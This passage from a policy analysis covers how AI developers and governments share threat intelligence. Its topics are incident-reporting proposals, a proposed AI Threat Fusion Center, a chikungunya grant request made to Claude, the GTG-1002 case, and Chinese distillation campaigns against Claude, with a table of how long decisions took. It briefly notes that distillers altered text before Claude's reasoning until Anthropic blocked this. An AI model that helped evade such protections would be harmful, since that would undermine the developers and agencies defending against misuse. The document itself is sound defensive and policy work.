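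Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, including unexpected events and safety failures that harmed nobody. GTG-1002 would clearly qualify under that test. The main objection is that companies have a reason to look less hard if they must report what they find. Arnold and Llerena suggest setting minimum standards for risk assessment and letting companies combine and anonymise their reports. They also want agencies to pass reports on, because some state laws restrict sharing what developers disclose about their internal models.

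### Proposals for joint analysis

Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center where the government and the leading AI companies would analyse threats together. Agencies would share classified intelligence about who is trying to acquire dangerous capabilities, and companies would share what suspicious users ask their models. She would start with biological weapons, where real cases are rare, and industry and government have no established way to exchange information. Other think tanks have proposed related measures, including a federal point of contact for AI risks and more sharing of government intelligence with developers.

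One of Anthropic's biological cases shows what such a centre could add. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, a user asked in May for help with a grant application for research on altering the chikungunya virus, intended for a military research institute. Anthropic's Jacob Klein said the company didn't know whether anyone meant to use the research for a weapon. An intelligence agency might know something about the institute but would not see the request.

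Hersman discusses several obstacles herself:

- Competition law worries companies that pool information. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* cites an April report by Bloomberg that members of the Frontier Model Forum shared little about distillation because they were unsure what the law allowed. In 2014 the American competition authorities announced that sharing cybersecurity information should not cause such problems, and Just Security proposes a similar statement for AI.
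- Export controls forbid passing on some information about weapons, so a company that finds something dangerous may be legally safer if it tells nobody.
- Security clearances take a long time and are limited to US citizens, while AI companies employ many foreigners. Most staff would have to work from summaries with the secret details removed.
- Companies may not trust the government. Hersman wants rules that keep it from using what they share to punish them, but she wrote a month after it had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

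The civil liberties objection is the hardest to answer. People who use a chatbot do not expect an intelligence agency to read the conversation. Hersman would therefore keep identifiable user logs out of the centre and separate it from domestic law enforcement and foreign intelligence collection. In the chikungunya case, however, the important facts were who was asking and for which institute. Without them, the agencies could say little about the request, but sharing them would bring a scientist who may have done nothing wrong to the attention of an intelligence service. As a possible compromise, the company could send only the institute's name at first and identify the user only if the agencies can explain why they need to know.

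A joint centre would also make findings harder to check. Outsiders spotted the weaknesses in the GTG-1002 report and the September advisory because both were public.

### Who reads strategic intelligence

Surveys of security organisations reveal more about what threat intelligence teams produce than about how senior managers use it. In the SANS Institute's 2020 survey of people who work with threat intelligence, respondents mainly used it to detect, prevent and respond to attacks, which is operational work. Fewer than half said their organisation had written down the questions its intelligence should answer.

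The respondents were volunteers, and most worked in security. They can say that they sent a report to the board, but not whether it changed the budget. A better survey would ask board members to name a decision that a report changed and check their answers against the minutes.

Unlike many trend reports, the distillation findings went to specific people who had the power to act on them. Anthropic addressed its June letter to the chair and the ranking member of a Senate committee shortly before a hearing on AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports that White House officials also received the accusation.

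### How long the decisions took

Strategic findings take much longer than operational ones to lead to a decision. As the delay grows, it tends to get harder to tell whether the finding led to the decision, because more events in between could have caused it.

| Finding | Decision | Time between them | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts used by GTG-1002 | Anthropic bans them | Within the ten-day investigation | Very strong |
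| Distillers change the text before Claude's reasoning | Anthropic blocks such changes for new API accounts | Not published | Strong |
| Some techniques mark the riskiest of 832 accounts | Anthropic widens its probes | Up to 15 months after the earliest cases | Fairly strong, but no results published |
| Chinese companies distil Claude (February 2026) | White House memo | Two months | Strong |
| The same | Advisory by three agencies | Six and a half months | Moderate, because the agencies had other evidence |
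| The same | Licences for data centres abroad | Nine months | Weak |

The delay was longer than the two-month gap before the memo suggests. Anthropic notes that OpenAI had been warning about distillation since early 2025, more than a year before the White House acted. MiniMax, by contrast, redirected its campaign to a new model in one day.

Some of this delay is justified, because sanctions on Alibaba would be hard to undo and would affect American companies that do business with it, whereas a developer can reverse a mistaken ban in minutes. Just Security warns that blocking sanctions could disrupt payments and hosting, and raise difficult questions for American firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models.

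A late decision also does less harm when the finding stays true. If defenders block a malicious domain two months late, attackers have usually abandoned it already, but distillation was still growing when the White House issued its memo. The details may still change before anyone acts. Anthropic named three companies in February, and by September its largest case concerned a different company.
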